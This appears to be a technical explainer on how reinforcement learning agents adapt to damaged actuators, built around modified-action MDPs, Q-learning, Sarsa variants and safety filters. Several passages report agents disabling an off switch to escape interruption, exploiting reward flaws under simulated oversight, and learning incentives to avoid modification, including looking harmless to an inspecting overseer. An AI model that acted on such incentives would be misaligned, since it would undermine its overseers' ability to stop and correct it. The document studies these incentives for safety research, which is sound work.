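# How reinforcement learning agents adapt to degraded actuators and lost capabilities

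## How a learning agent chooses actions, and what changes when an actuator fails

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent that controls a robot acts through actuators, which are parts such as motors, joints, and grippers that turn its decisions into effects. Actuators wear out, break in accidents, and sometimes break because of how the agent used them. Degradation is the partial or total loss of an actuator's effect, whatever the cause. Self-damage is degradation caused by the agent's own actions.

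A conventional controller with fixed rules keeps sending the same commands to a broken motor. A learning agent usually changes its behaviour after a fault, because the fault changes the rewards it receives. It may adapt by finding another way to do the job with its remaining capabilities. It may also keep commanding a movement that no longer happens, or learn to avoid the repair that would restore it. Much of this follows from how the agent calculates its preferences from experience.

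### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) starts from the standard definition: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor.

A state describes the situation at one moment and must include everything that affects what happens next. For a robot, that includes the condition of its own body. If a joint has failed and the state leaves this out, the same action in the same state will have different results before and after the fault, and the model will no longer match the world.

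The agent receives a reward, a single number, after each action. The designer chooses the reward function, and the agent has no other information about what its task is. Unless the designer adds a penalty for damage, a broken arm matters only if it reduces the rewards the agent collects later.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards scaled down:

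G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for using it. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even if the agent runs forever, and the agent has a reason to reach rewards sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1.0 that is 15 steps away counts for 0.86 now, and one that is 17 steps away counts for 0.84. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that everything stops at the next step. An agent with a low γ therefore has little reason to limit wear on an arm that it will need in a hundred steps.

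Many tasks are divided into episodes, which are separate attempts that each end in a terminal state. If episodes are sure to be short, γ can be 1, and the return is then the plain sum of the rewards.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a stated policy. The value depends on that policy. For example, straining a joint to save time may have a high value if the robot is assumed to behave flawlessly afterwards, but a low value if it is assumed to behave as it really will with a strained joint. An agent that knew the action values of the best possible policy could act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state, called the greedy action.

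### The Q-learning and Sarsa updates

The agent does not know the action values, so it estimates them. In the simplest case it keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, starts with arbitrary numbers, and corrects one entry after each step. Suppose it was in state s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. Q-learning then makes this correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

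The arrow means "replace the old entry with". Inside the brackets, r is the reward just received, and γ max Q(s′, a′) is the discounted value of the best action a′ available in the new state s′, according to the current table. Their sum is the target, a new estimate of the action's value. Subtracting the old entry from the target gives the error, and the learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of that error to correct in one update.

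Setting α to one over the number of visits to a table entry averages all past targets, while a constant α gives more weight to recent ones. Langlois and Everitt used the visit count in most of their experiments, but learning was extremely slow in a test where a supervisor could halt the agent for the rest of an episode, because the low value of being halted took too long to propagate back through the table. They fixed α at 0.1 for that test.

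Sarsa differs in one term:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The SARSA update uses the value of a′, the action that the agent actually takes next, good or bad, rather than the maximum value over all possible next actions. SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action, which are the data that one update needs. Rummery and Niranjan introduced the method in 1994, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still presents it as the standard counterpart to Q-learning.

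The missing max matters only because the agent sometimes takes actions other than the greedy one, which it must do to discover that its estimates are wrong. A common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon) and the greedy action the rest of the time. Sarsa's estimates therefore include the reward lost to the agent's own random moves. Sarsa is an on-policy method because it learns the value of the policy that the agent is following. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns the value of the greedy policy from data that an exploring agent produces.

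In a standard example, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge. Suppose ε and α are both 0.1, and the agent moves one square along the edge. Its entry for this move is −6. In the new square, the best action has a value of −5, and the step over the edge has a value of −110. The Q-learning target is −1 + (−5) = −6, so the entry stays the same whatever the agent does next. If the agent's next move is a random step over the edge, the Sarsa target is −1 + (−110) = −111, and the entry drops from −6 to −16.5. With four possible moves, this slip happens on 2.5% of the steps along the edge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that Sarsa therefore settles on a path further from the cliff, while Q-learning learns the edge route and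 the agent keeps falling off during training.

Neither is wrong, because they solve different problems, and both settle on the edge route if the agent gradually stops exploring. The randomness in the cliff problem comes from the agent's exploration, which the designer can reduce to zero, but the designer can't turn off the randomness caused by a worn-out motor.

### What a failed actuator changes

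By convention, a robot's motors and linkages are part of the environment, not the agent, because the agent cannot change them at will. Under this convention, a fault is a change in the environment, so the same command now has a different result. The policy selects the commanded action, and the executed action is what the robot actually does. The two are the same in an intact robot, so the formulas above do not need to distinguish them.

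When the commanded action differs from the executed one, the symbol a in the update is ambiguous. Suppose the robot commands a lift, the gripper slips, and the parcel drops. The agent lowers its estimate for whichever action its data record, lifting or dropping. Langlois and Everitt handle this by adding to the MDP a function that turns the policy into executed actions, and they call the result a modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP). The same ambiguity affects a′ in Sarsa, but not the max in Q-learning, which does not depend on the action taken next.

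A fault also leaves the agent with a table of values it learned when its body was intact. Each update corrects only the entry for the action that just occurred, so the agent learns more slowly about movements it rarely used than about those it relies on, and the best substitute may be among the rarely used ones. The usual remedy is exploration, and the theorems that guarantee Q-learning's convergence require the agent to keep visiting every state-action pair indefinitely. But Langlois and Everitt point out that ε-greedy exploration no longer guarantees these visits when something alters the agent's actions. If a joint has seized, for example, the agent can command the movement repeatedly without ever making it.

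### Three questions about a damaged agent

People who ask whether an agent "handles damage well" may mean whether it avoids damaging itself, whether it adapts once damage has happened, or whether it develops harmful avoidance. Harmful avoidance is learned avoidance of something useful or intended, such as a working joint, a repair, or an interruption (a human or a safety system overriding or stopping the agent). A good agent does the first two and not the third, but knowing whether an agent does one of these is little help in predicting the others.

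*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest evidence, using two gridworlds, which are small test environments laid out like chessboards. In the first, the agent walks to a gold coin worth 50 points and can pick up a flask of whisky worth 5 on the way. Drinking the whisky makes most of the agent's later moves random, which represents self-damage. In the second, the agent's route crosses a square where it has a 50% chance of being stopped until the episode ends. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the stopping mechanism, but the designers want it to leave the button alone.

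Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on slightly altered versions of both tests. Q-learning left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Evolution strategies, a method that keeps no action values and searches directly for policies with a high total reward, avoided the whisky but disabled the switch, so each algorithm passed one test and failed the other. The remaining two algorithms were versions of Sarsa, extended to altered actions in different ways. One behaved like Q-learning and the other like evolution strategies. Both versions are on-policy, so being on-policy does not by itself predict the outcome, although Leike and colleagues had used it to explain their own results. These are toy problems, and the experiments are several years old. But for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa, the results agree with what Langlois and Everitt proved about the values each algorithm converges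 to, so the split is hard to dismiss as a quirk of small grids.

The two tests also differ in whether the failure lowers the agent's reward. An agent that drinks the whisky earns less than it could have, while one that disables the off switch earns more. Leike and colleagues therefore scored their agents with a hidden performance function as well as the visible reward. Harmful avoidance can affect reward in either direction. Refusing to use a working joint lowers it, whereas escaping interruption usually raises it, so a rising reward curve is no evidence that the agent allows interruption.

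Adaptation is separate from the other two for simpler reasons. If an engineer trains an agent whose arm is broken from the start of every episode, the agent may learn to cope well, but nobody will know whether it would have avoided breaking the arm, because it never had the choice. The reverse can be a problem in practice. An agent that is very good at protecting itself gets little experience of being damaged, so if an accident breaks its arm anyway, its estimates for that situation may be little better than the arbitrary numbers it started with.

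An agent that declines to lift with a faulty arm is adapting. If a mechanic fixes the arm and the agent still declines, the same behaviour becomes harmful avoidance, even though the agent has not changed any entry in its table.

The whisky gridworld is a limited model of damage because drinking gives the agent nothing to work around. Its best plan is still much the same, to head for the gold, though it carries out that plan less reliably. A real fault often takes away one movement and leaves others intact, so a useful example needs a second-best action that still works.

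### The parcel robot

In a simple example, a robot with one arm has one parcel to deliver. Each episode begins with the arm intact. The robot can either carry the parcel carefully, which earns a reward of 8 and ends the episode, or force its arm, which earns 2 immediately but damages the arm and leaves the parcel undelivered. With a damaged arm, it can lift the parcel, push it along the floor, or drop it. Each of these three actions ends the episode.

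| State of the arm | Action executed | Reward | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | Carry carefully | 8 | Episode ends |
| Intact | Force the arm | 2 | Arm damaged, robot acts again |
| Damaged | Lift | 10 | Episode ends |
| Damaged | Push | 4 | Episode ends |
| Damaged | Drop | 0 | Episode ends |

When the robot commands a lift with the damaged arm, the arm executes a drop instead 90% of the time and lifts the other 10%. Pushes and drops happen as commanded. The reward depends on the executed action, so a lift that turns into a drop earns 0. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), so the return of an episode is the sum of its one or two rewards.

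Lifting with a damaged arm has the largest reward in the table, but the arm can seldom complete a lift. A learner's first choice will therefore depend on whether it values the damaged state by the lifts it can command or by the lifts it can complete.

In this example, self-damage is the choice to force the arm, and adaptation is the later choice among lifting, pushing and dropping. To include harmful avoidance, the example would also need a mechanic who could restore the arm or an operator who could stop the robot.

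The example simplifies the robot's problem by including the arm's condition in the state. Leike and colleagues likewise let their agent observe whether it had drunk the whisky. Many real machines have no sensor for a worn gear or a slipping belt, so the agent has to infer the fault from movements that come out wrong. *Reinforcement Learning* classes such problems as partially observable. In principle, an agent can solve them by keeping a running estimate of the hidden condition and acting on it, but the exact calculation is intractable in general, so practical systems approximate it.

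## Where damage is recorded in the learning problem

Whoever writes the simulator, or the code that stores the robot's experience, chooses how a broken arm appears in the learning problem. The break can change what an action does, which action is recorded as taken, which actions are available, how much reward follows, what the agent observes, or when the episode ends. Depending on that choice, the agent can learn very different things from the same damage.

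### Six ways to represent a fault

A designer can naturally model worn tyres as a change to the transition function, the rule that gives the probability of each next state. The wheels turn as commanded, but the robot slides and covers less ground. When a motor fails to respond to a command, the action never happens, so the change lies between command and execution. The boundary between these cases depends on how the designer defines the actions. The sliding robot executed its action if that action is defined as "turn the wheels", but not if it is defined as "move forward one metre".

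If a gripper falls off, an engineer can delete gripping from the set of available actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes this technique, called action masking, as a way to keep agents from taking unsafe actions. In Q-learning, the agent then explores only permitted actions, and the update takes the maximum only over actions permitted in the next state. If the parcel robot's designer masked lifting when the arm was damaged, the best value in that state would be 4, for pushing, instead of 10. Because a mask can only permit an action or remove it, it would be a poor way to represent a joint that has lost a fifth of its strength.

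A joint with a dry bearing may still follow every command but use more energy. If the designer subtracts energy use from the reward, the agent's value estimates for actions that use that joint fall. Damage can also change only the observation, as when a robot falls and bends the sensor that measures a joint's angle but the joint itself still works.

Finally, damage can end the episode, as when a simulator resets a walking robot that has fallen over. The agent then loses all its later rewards, which punishes it only if those rewards are positive. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the goal is 20 steps away, and reaching it earns nothing extra. An agent that walks to the goal gets a total of −20, while one that breaks its leg on the first step, ending the episode, gets −1.

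### The modified-action decision process

Langlois and Everitt designed the MAMDP for the gap between command and execution. It adds a sixth element, P_A, to the states S, actions A, transition probabilities P_S(s′ | s, a), rewards R(s, a) and discount factor γ of an ordinary MDP:

(S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ)

The action-selection function P_A(a | π, s) gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. Transitions and rewards both depend on the executed action. If P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s), nothing alters the agent's actions and the MAMDP is an ordinary MDP.

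Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy. The empirical policy, π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s), is what an observer would measure by counting executed actions. An optimal virtual policy is one that earns the highest expected return after P_A has altered its actions. (The definition requires γ to be below 1, but γ = 1 does no harm in the parcel example, where every episode ends within two actions.)

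The function takes the whole policy as input, so it can represent much more than worn motors. One example in the paper is a constraint that sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. If a policy lifts with probability 0.5, pushes with 0.3 and drops with 0.2, and a supervisor forbids lifting, the empirical policy pushes with probability 0.6 and drops with 0.4.

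The original MAMDP diagram has an arrow from the modification to the policy, which could suggest that the agent observes the modification before acting. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the diagram with separate variables for the agent's decision and the action after a possible override, to show that the decision depends only on the state. Modifications can still shape the policy through training, but the agent gets no warning that its next command will fail.

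For the parcel robot, P_A leaves every action unchanged while the arm is intact. With a damaged arm, it is:

P_A(lift | π, damaged) = 0.1 π(lift | damaged)

P_A(push | π, damaged) = π(push | damaged)

P_A(drop | π, damaged) = π(drop | damaged) + 0.9 π(lift | damaged)

If the virtual policy always lifts, the empirical policy lifts 10% of the time and drops 90% of the time, for an average reward of 1. A policy that always pushes earns 4.

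### Two logs of one failed lift

Suppose the damaged robot commands a lift and the parcel drops. The code that stores the experience could write either of these records:

| What the log holds | State | Action | Reward | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commanded action | Damaged | Lift | 0 | Episode ends |
| Executed action | Damaged | Drop | 0 | Episode ends |

A log can accurately record either the action the agent commanded or the action its damaged actuator executed, but the choice determines which value Q-learning updates. For example, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 might have a table with 10 for lifting and 0 for dropping. Suppose it commands a lift, the actuator executes a drop, and the update target is 0. If the log records the commanded action, Q-learning lowers the value for lifting from 10 to 9. If it records the executed action, Q-learning updates the value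 for dropping, which stays at 0, and the value for lifting remains 10.

The difference grows with experience. When the log holds commands, one lift in ten earns 10 and the others earn nothing, so the entry for lifting falls towards 1, and the agent switches to pushing once the entry drops below 4. When the log holds executed actions, only successful lifts count as lifts. Each earned 10, so the entry stays at 10 and the agent keeps commanding lifts that fail nine times out of ten. The entry is correct for a lift that happens, but the agent needs the value of attempting one, and the log doesn't record attempts.

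Langlois and Everitt's versions of Q-learning and Sarsa all store the executed action, and what each converges to depends on how it values the next action.

Engineers face the same choice when they build safety filters, which are programs that check each command and replace unsafe ones before the robot executes them. Krasowski and colleagues list four options: store the commanded action, store the commanded action and subtract a penalty from its reward, store the executed action, or store both the penalised command and the executed action as separate records. They expected commanded actions to suit on-policy methods, because the current policy chose them, and thought executed actions might suit off-policy methods better.

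The comparison used a simulated quadrotor and five algorithms, with ten runs each. Averaged over the algorithms, storing commanded actions with a penalty earned the most reward and needed the fewest interventions from the filter. Storing executed actions seemed to help only when the filter picked the safe action nearest to the command, and it reduced performance when the filter picked a safe action at random. An average over all five algorithms can't confirm the expected difference between on-policy and off-policy methods.

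These results do not apply directly to damage. A safety filter leaves safe commands unchanged, so an agent that learns from executed actions that gentle braking works well can command gentle braking next time and get it. With a worn motor, the agent may command gentle braking and get a different action.

### When a fault can become part of the transitions

Storing commands turns some MAMDPs back into ordinary MDPs. "Command a lift" becomes an action like any other, and its failures become chance events in the environment. Let F(a | c, s) be the probability that command c in state s results in executed action a. The new transition probabilities and rewards are averages over the possible executed actions:

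P′(s′ | s, c) = Σₐ F(a | c, s) P_S(s′ | s, a)

R′(s, c) = Σₐ F(a | c, s) R(s, a)

For a lift with the damaged arm, the new reward is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Any algorithm for ordinary MDPs can now handle the fault without changes.

Langlois and Everitt point out that this rewriting is possible only if P_A depends on the policy through π(s), the policy's output in the current state. They add that Q-learning would have learned to avoid the whisky if the whisky gridworld had stored the moves the agent chose instead of the random moves it made.

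Most mechanical faults meet the condition. A slipping gear's response depends on the command it receives, not on what the robot would have done in some other situation. A motor that overheats after a series of hard movements also meets the condition, provided the state includes the motor's temperature.

Langlois and Everitt built an environment called Simulation-Oversight that doesn't meet this condition. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In either place, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns one point more. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with an abort, which gives a reward of −3.

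The result of commanding an exploit in reality therefore depends on what the agent would do in a different state. No fixed F(a | c, s) can describe this, because the probabilities change when the policy changes in that other state. Hardware limits can cause the same problem. If an engineer rounds a neural network's weights to fit the network onto a small chip, its action in one state may change because of weights it learned for another.

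The condition also needs care when policies are random. In an example from Langlois and Everitt's appendix, the environment replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. If the policy chooses action 3 with probability 0.99, the environment carries out action 3 whenever the agent picks it. The replacement depends only on the policy's output in the current state, but that output is a set of probabilities, so a log of single commands can't capture the replacement. The log would have to treat the full set of probabilities as the action.

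### The multiplicative fault model

Robotics often represents a partial loss with a single multiplication. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give each joint a health value h, from 0 for a joint that no longer responds to 1 for a fully working one:

executed action = h × command

A robot with twelve joints has twelve health values, one for each joint's command. The executed action determines how the robot moves, but the command stays in the data, so the fault fits the rewriting above. For a given h, each command leads to exactly one executed action, so the fault adds no randomness.

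Suppose a joint has a health of 0.6 and the task needs a torque of 6 newton-metres. An agent that learns from its commands can discover that it needs to command 10. An agent that learns from executed torques would find that 6 is enough, command 6, and get 3.6.

The same formula has a different effect on robots whose policies set target positions. The policy's output is an offset from a default pose, so multiplying it by h shrinks the offset. At h = 0, the controller still drives the joint toward its default position, whereas a real joint without power would go limp. Zhang and colleagues used this version for two of their walking robots, the four-legged Go2 and the two-legged Cassie. All their experiments were in simulation, and they left locked joints and delayed responses to future work.

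### Damage the agent cannot observe

The parcel robot has separate table entries for an intact and a damaged arm. Without a sensor for the arm's condition, it would have one entry for lifting, which would average over both cases.

In a variant of the example, the robot can lift, push, or drop in either condition, and the log records commands. Lifting is worth 10 with an intact arm and 1 with a damaged one, and pushing is always worth 4. If the arm is damaged in half of the episodes, the entry for lifting settles around 5.5. The robot therefore always lifts and earns 5.5 on average, while a robot that could sense the damage would earn 7. If the arm is damaged in 80% of the episodes, the entry settles around 2.8 and the robot always pushes, even when its arm is intact. The robot switches from lifting to pushing when the arm is damaged in more than two-thirds of the episodes. An agent that can't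 sense damage can therefore learn either to ignore it or to stop using a working arm, depending on how common damage was in its experience.

The timing of the fault also matters. If an arm breaks after completing 1,000 lifts and the learning rate is one over the number of visits, the robot needs about 2,000 more attempts before the entry drops below 4. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, it needs about 11 on average.

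In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the policy never receives the true health values after training and has to rely on an estimate from the last ten steps. They also trained a policy on the same range of faults without this estimate. On flat ground, the simulated Go2 had an average return of 36.07 with the estimate and 18.22 without it. A policy that had never trained with faults scored 12.37. Training with faults therefore helped somewhat, but it helped far more when the policy also had information about which joints were weak. In a block-stacking task, training with faults but no estimate gave a success rate of 11.1%, compared with 12.2% for no fault training, but with three runs per method this gap is too small to mean much. Removing the health estimate also removed the ten-step history, so part of the benefit may come from having any memory of recent steps.

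### Action aliasing

Some faults make different commands have the same effect. If a joint's health is 0, this is true of all commands to it. If a worn motor can't produce more than 5 newton-metres, commands of 6, 8, and 20 all produce 5. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) use the term action aliasing for cases where several commands produce the same executed action. They studied it in safety filters that replace each unsafe command with the nearest safe one.

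Aliasing is a problem for algorithms in which a network called the critic estimates the value of each command and the policy follows the slope of that estimate upward. If 6, 8, and 20 all execute as 5, an accurate critic gives them the same value. A policy that commands 20 then has no slope to follow, even if the best torque would be 3.

Markgraf and colleagues compared two places to put the filter. When it is part of the environment, the algorithm works with the original commands and the critic has to learn the filter's effect from data. When it is part of the policy, the critic evaluates the executed actions, and the algorithm calculates how the filter's output changes with its input. They proved that the best achievable values are the same in both cases, so any difference comes from the learning process.

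Aliasing affects the two designs differently. With the filter in the environment, the slope disappears completely only if the critic is accurate, and an imperfect critic may leave some slope. If the filter is in the policy instead, its output doesn't change along the aliased direction, so the slope in that direction is exactly zero regardless of the critic's accuracy.

The experiments covered four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles, and managing a building's energy use. With TD3, an algorithm whose policy gives a single command for each state, the two designs did about equally well on the pendulum. Putting the filter in the environment worked clearly better on the other three tasks, and some runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. With A2C, which uses random policies and a critic that values states rather than actions,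 the two designs make identical updates, and the results were the same.

A penalty that grows with the distance between the commanded and executed actions restores the slope, because a command of 20 is then penalized more than a command of 6. With remedies like this, TD3 did at least as well with the filter in the policy as with the filter in the environment, but the version with the filter in the policy needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. On the pendulum, large penalties made the version with the filter in the environment perform much worse.

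An override that ignores the command removes even more information. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) models this as a mixture in which a fixed intervention policy chooses the action in state s with probability g(s), and the agent's own policy chooses it otherwise. Methods that adjust the policy's probabilities directly learn only from the steps without an intervention, which is one step in ten if g(s) is 0.9. The policy can therefore remain unreliable in the states where interventions are most common.

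A dead joint leaves the agent in a similar position. Unless the designer penalises the commands themselves, the reward doesn't depend on what the agent sends to that joint, so those commands can drift as the rest of the policy changes. After a repair, the joint will execute the drifted commands.

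## Which learning algorithms take altered actions into account

In an ordinary MDP, an agent can find an optimal policy by searching for the policy with the highest return, solving an equation for the best possible action values, or repeatedly evaluating and improving its current policy. Langlois and Everitt showed that these approaches can lead to different policies when executed actions differ from commanded ones. Evaluating a policy can also mean two different things in a MAMDP, so there are four objectives in all, each a condition that the finished policy has to satisfy. A learner's behaviour after long training depends on which objective its algorithm is solving.

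### Reward maximisation

The simplest objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

π = argmax E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π ]

Argmax gives the policy that maximizes the expression, and E is the expected value. The rewards are the ones the agent actually collects when it runs π, after any changes to its actions. By Proposition 1, which follows from the definition of an optimal policy, a policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal for the MAMDP.

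Evolution strategies optimize this objective. The version in the experiments, UH-CMA-ES, samples a batch of policies around its current best guess, runs each one, and moves the guess towards those with the highest total reward. It does not attribute rewards to individual actions, so logging commanded rather than executed actions makes no difference.

Ignoring the individual steps also makes learning much slower, which is why Langlois and Everitt call direct reward maximisation relatively rare. They prove no convergence theorem for UH-CMA-ES. It is a local search, so it can get stuck on a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

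### Bellman optimality

Q-learning looks for action values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, together with a policy that is greedy for those values:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

π(s) = argmax Q(s, a)

The expectation is over the next state s′. The action-selection function P_A appears in neither line. The equations are the same as for the unaltered MDP, so they have the same solutions. By Proposition 2, a policy and a table of values satisfy the objective on a MAMDP if and only if they are optimal for the underlying MDP.

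An agent can train for years on a worn arm and still learn the best policy for an arm that always executes the chosen action. This happens because the log records the actions the agent executed rather than the ones it chose, so failed lifts never lower the estimated value of lifting. The update then takes the max over next actions, as if the agent could always execute the one with the highest value.

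Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that Q-learning ignores interruptions. Proposition 2 and the matching convergence theorem extend this to any alteration, including ones that depend on the agent's whole policy.

### Virtual and empirical policy values

Sarsa evaluates the current policy instead of taking a max. In a MAMDP, someone has to decide where the next action a′ comes from. If it comes from the agent's own policy, the result is the virtual policy value:

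Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π(a′ | s′)

If it is the action that actually takes place, the result is the empirical policy value:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from P_A(a′ | π, s′)

Both objectives also require the policy to be greedy for its own values.

The virtual objective again omits P_A. By the policy improvement theorem, a policy that is greedy for its own values in an ordinary MDP is optimal there. The virtual objective therefore has the same solutions as Bellman optimality, namely the optimal policy and values of the unaltered MDP (Proposition 3). The matching algorithm, Virtual Sarsa, observes the next state, draws a fresh a′ from the agent's policy, and uses the value of a′ in the update, even though the robot may never execute it.

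Empirical Sarsa waits for the next step and uses the action that the robot executed. By Proposition 4, its values for any fixed policy π equal the ordinary action values of the empirical policy π̇. They are therefore the correct returns for executing an action now, accounting for any later alterations to the robot's actions.

The weakness of the empirical objective is its greedy step, which compares actions as if the agent were certain to carry out the one it chose. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes the resulting learner as ignoring alterations to its current action but accounting for alterations to later ones.

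### When the algorithms converge

Langlois and Everitt derive their convergence results for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa from a single theorem. It concerns updates of the form

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

where a′ can come from any rule. With bounded rewards, the table converges with probability 1 to a unique limit if three conditions hold:

- The rule for choosing a′ settles down as training goes on.
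- For every pair of state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number. One over the visit count meets this condition if the pair keeps occurring, and a constant rate does not.
- Some table of values is consistent with the rule that training settles on.

The proof shows that each update shrinks the largest expected error by at least a factor of γ, apart from a term that goes to zero as the rule converges.

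Q-learning uses the max in its update rule from the start, and a consistent table always exists, so the only remaining requirement is that every state-action pair keeps occurring. Both versions of Sarsa also require exploration to fade, so that the policy approaches the greedy one. Empirical Sarsa also requires its objective to have a solution, and sometimes there is none.

The experiments did not follow these conditions exactly. Langlois and Everitt kept exploration at 10% throughout and reported that this made no difference to the final policies in their environments. The constant learning rate in their off-switch test also did not meet the theorem's conditions.

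The requirement that pairs keep occurring applies to pairs of state and executed action. A damaged arm that completes one lift in ten meets this requirement as long as the robot keeps trying. If the arm never completes a lift, the requirement isn't met, and the entry for lifting keeps its initial value. If that value is 0, Q-learning identifies pushing as the best option and the robot behaves sensibly. If it is 10, the robot commands impossible lifts forever. Q-learning can therefore work better with an arm that has lost a movement completely than with one that still manages it occasionally.

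### The parcel robot solved

The parcel robot's episodes last at most two actions, so one can calculate the values backwards from the damaged state. If the log records executed actions, all three value-based methods learn that an executed lift is worth 10, a push 4 and a drop 0, but they learn different values for forcing the arm.

Q-learning updates its estimates as if the best action will always follow, so it values forcing the arm at 2 + 10 = 12 and carrying carefully at 8. The robot therefore forces its arm and then commands a lift, which fails nine times out of ten. It earns 2 + 1 = 3 per episode on average, but its estimate stays at 12. Virtual Sarsa reaches the same values because its greedy policy chooses to lift and its update treats the lift as certain to happen.

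Empirical Sarsa learns from what actually happens next. Its policy also commands lifts when the arm is damaged, and these earn only 1 on average. Forcing is therefore worth 3, so the robot carries the parcel carefully. But if an accident damages the arm anyway, the robot still values lifting at 10 and pushing at 4, so it commands a lift and earns 1 on average, when pushing would have earned 4.

A reward maximiser compares whole policies. If the robot forces the arm, the best it can do is push afterwards and earn 6. Carrying carefully earns 8, so it carries carefully. What it would do with a damaged arm depends on its training. If every episode begins with an intact arm and the robot always carries carefully, its choice in the damaged state doesn't affect the return, so training doesn't favour pushing over lifting. If some episodes begin with a damaged arm, the best policy pushes in those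 episodes. Local search isn't a problem in this example, because careful carrying earns at least 2 more than forcing the arm, whatever the robot does afterwards.

Q-learning can also get both decisions right if the log records commanded actions. Commanding a lift is then worth 1 and commanding a push is worth 4, so forcing is worth 2 + 4 = 6, compared with 8 for carrying.

| Learner | Action in the log | Value of forcing | Choice with intact arm | Command with damaged arm | Average reward from an intact start |
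| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Executed | 12 | Force | Lift | 3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Executed | 12 | Force | Lift | 3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Executed | 3 | Carry | Lift | 8 |
| Reward maximiser | Either | 6 at best | Carry | Push, if training includes damaged starts | 8 |
| Q-learning | Commanded | 6 | Carry | Push | 8 |

Constant exploration changes the learned values but not which action each algorithm learns to choose. If the robot picks a random action 10% of the time, the learned value of forcing is about 11.5 with Virtual Sarsa and about 3.1 with Empirical Sarsa.

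Empirical Sarsa's caution can also reduce its reward. Suppose careful carrying earned 5 instead of 8. The best plan would then be to force the arm and push the parcel, which would earn 6. Empirical Sarsa would still value forcing at 3, because that value reflects the failed lifts it would attempt after the damage instead of pushing. It would therefore carry the parcel carefully and earn 5.

### Why being on-policy does not predict the result

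In 2017, Leike and colleagues found that a Q-learning agent drank the whisky in their gridworld and a Sarsa agent avoided it. They attributed this to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning, which was a reasonable guess because only on-policy values include the reward an agent loses through its own mistakes.

In the parcel example, however, Virtual Sarsa makes the same choices as Q-learning, although Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they behave differently from Virtual Sarsa and, when the arm is damaged, from each other. Logging commanded actions instead of executed ones completely changes Q-learning's choices, even though it remains off-policy.

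The guess looked right partly because drinking in the original whisky test raised the agent's own exploration rate, so the extra randomness was part of the policy that Sarsa was evaluating. Virtual and Empirical Sarsa would give the same values in that case, because the policy's action is the one executed. Langlois and Everitt instead mixed the random moves into the agent's policy from outside. The executed action can then differ from the policy's action, and the two versions of Sarsa give different values because they use different actions in the update.

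Whether the alteration affects the values a learner compares is a more reliable predictor of its behaviour. The alteration can affect those values only through the next action, a′, if the log records executed actions, whereas if the log records commanded actions, it affects them through the rewards and transitions that follow each command.

### Two incentives to avoid modification

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a learner can respond to the prospect of altered actions. A learner has an adversarial state incentive if it prefers policies that steer the world towards states where alterations restrict it less. Examples are careful carrying, which keeps the parcel robot out of the damaged state, and disabling an off switch before anyone uses it.

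An adversarial policy incentive leads the learner to shape its policy so that the alteration does less harm at the present step. The learner might choose an action that won't trigger a constraint, or command a push because lifts fail. A more worrying example is a neural network whose internal workings look harmless to an overseer who inspects them before allowing it to act.

The formal definitions use influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show what affects what, with special nodes for decisions and rewards. A learner can have a reason to respond to P_A only if two paths lead from P_A to the same reward: a control path that passes through the policy and an information path that bypasses it. The diagram allows a policy incentive if the paths meet before the control path reaches any state, and a state incentive if they meet at a state or later.

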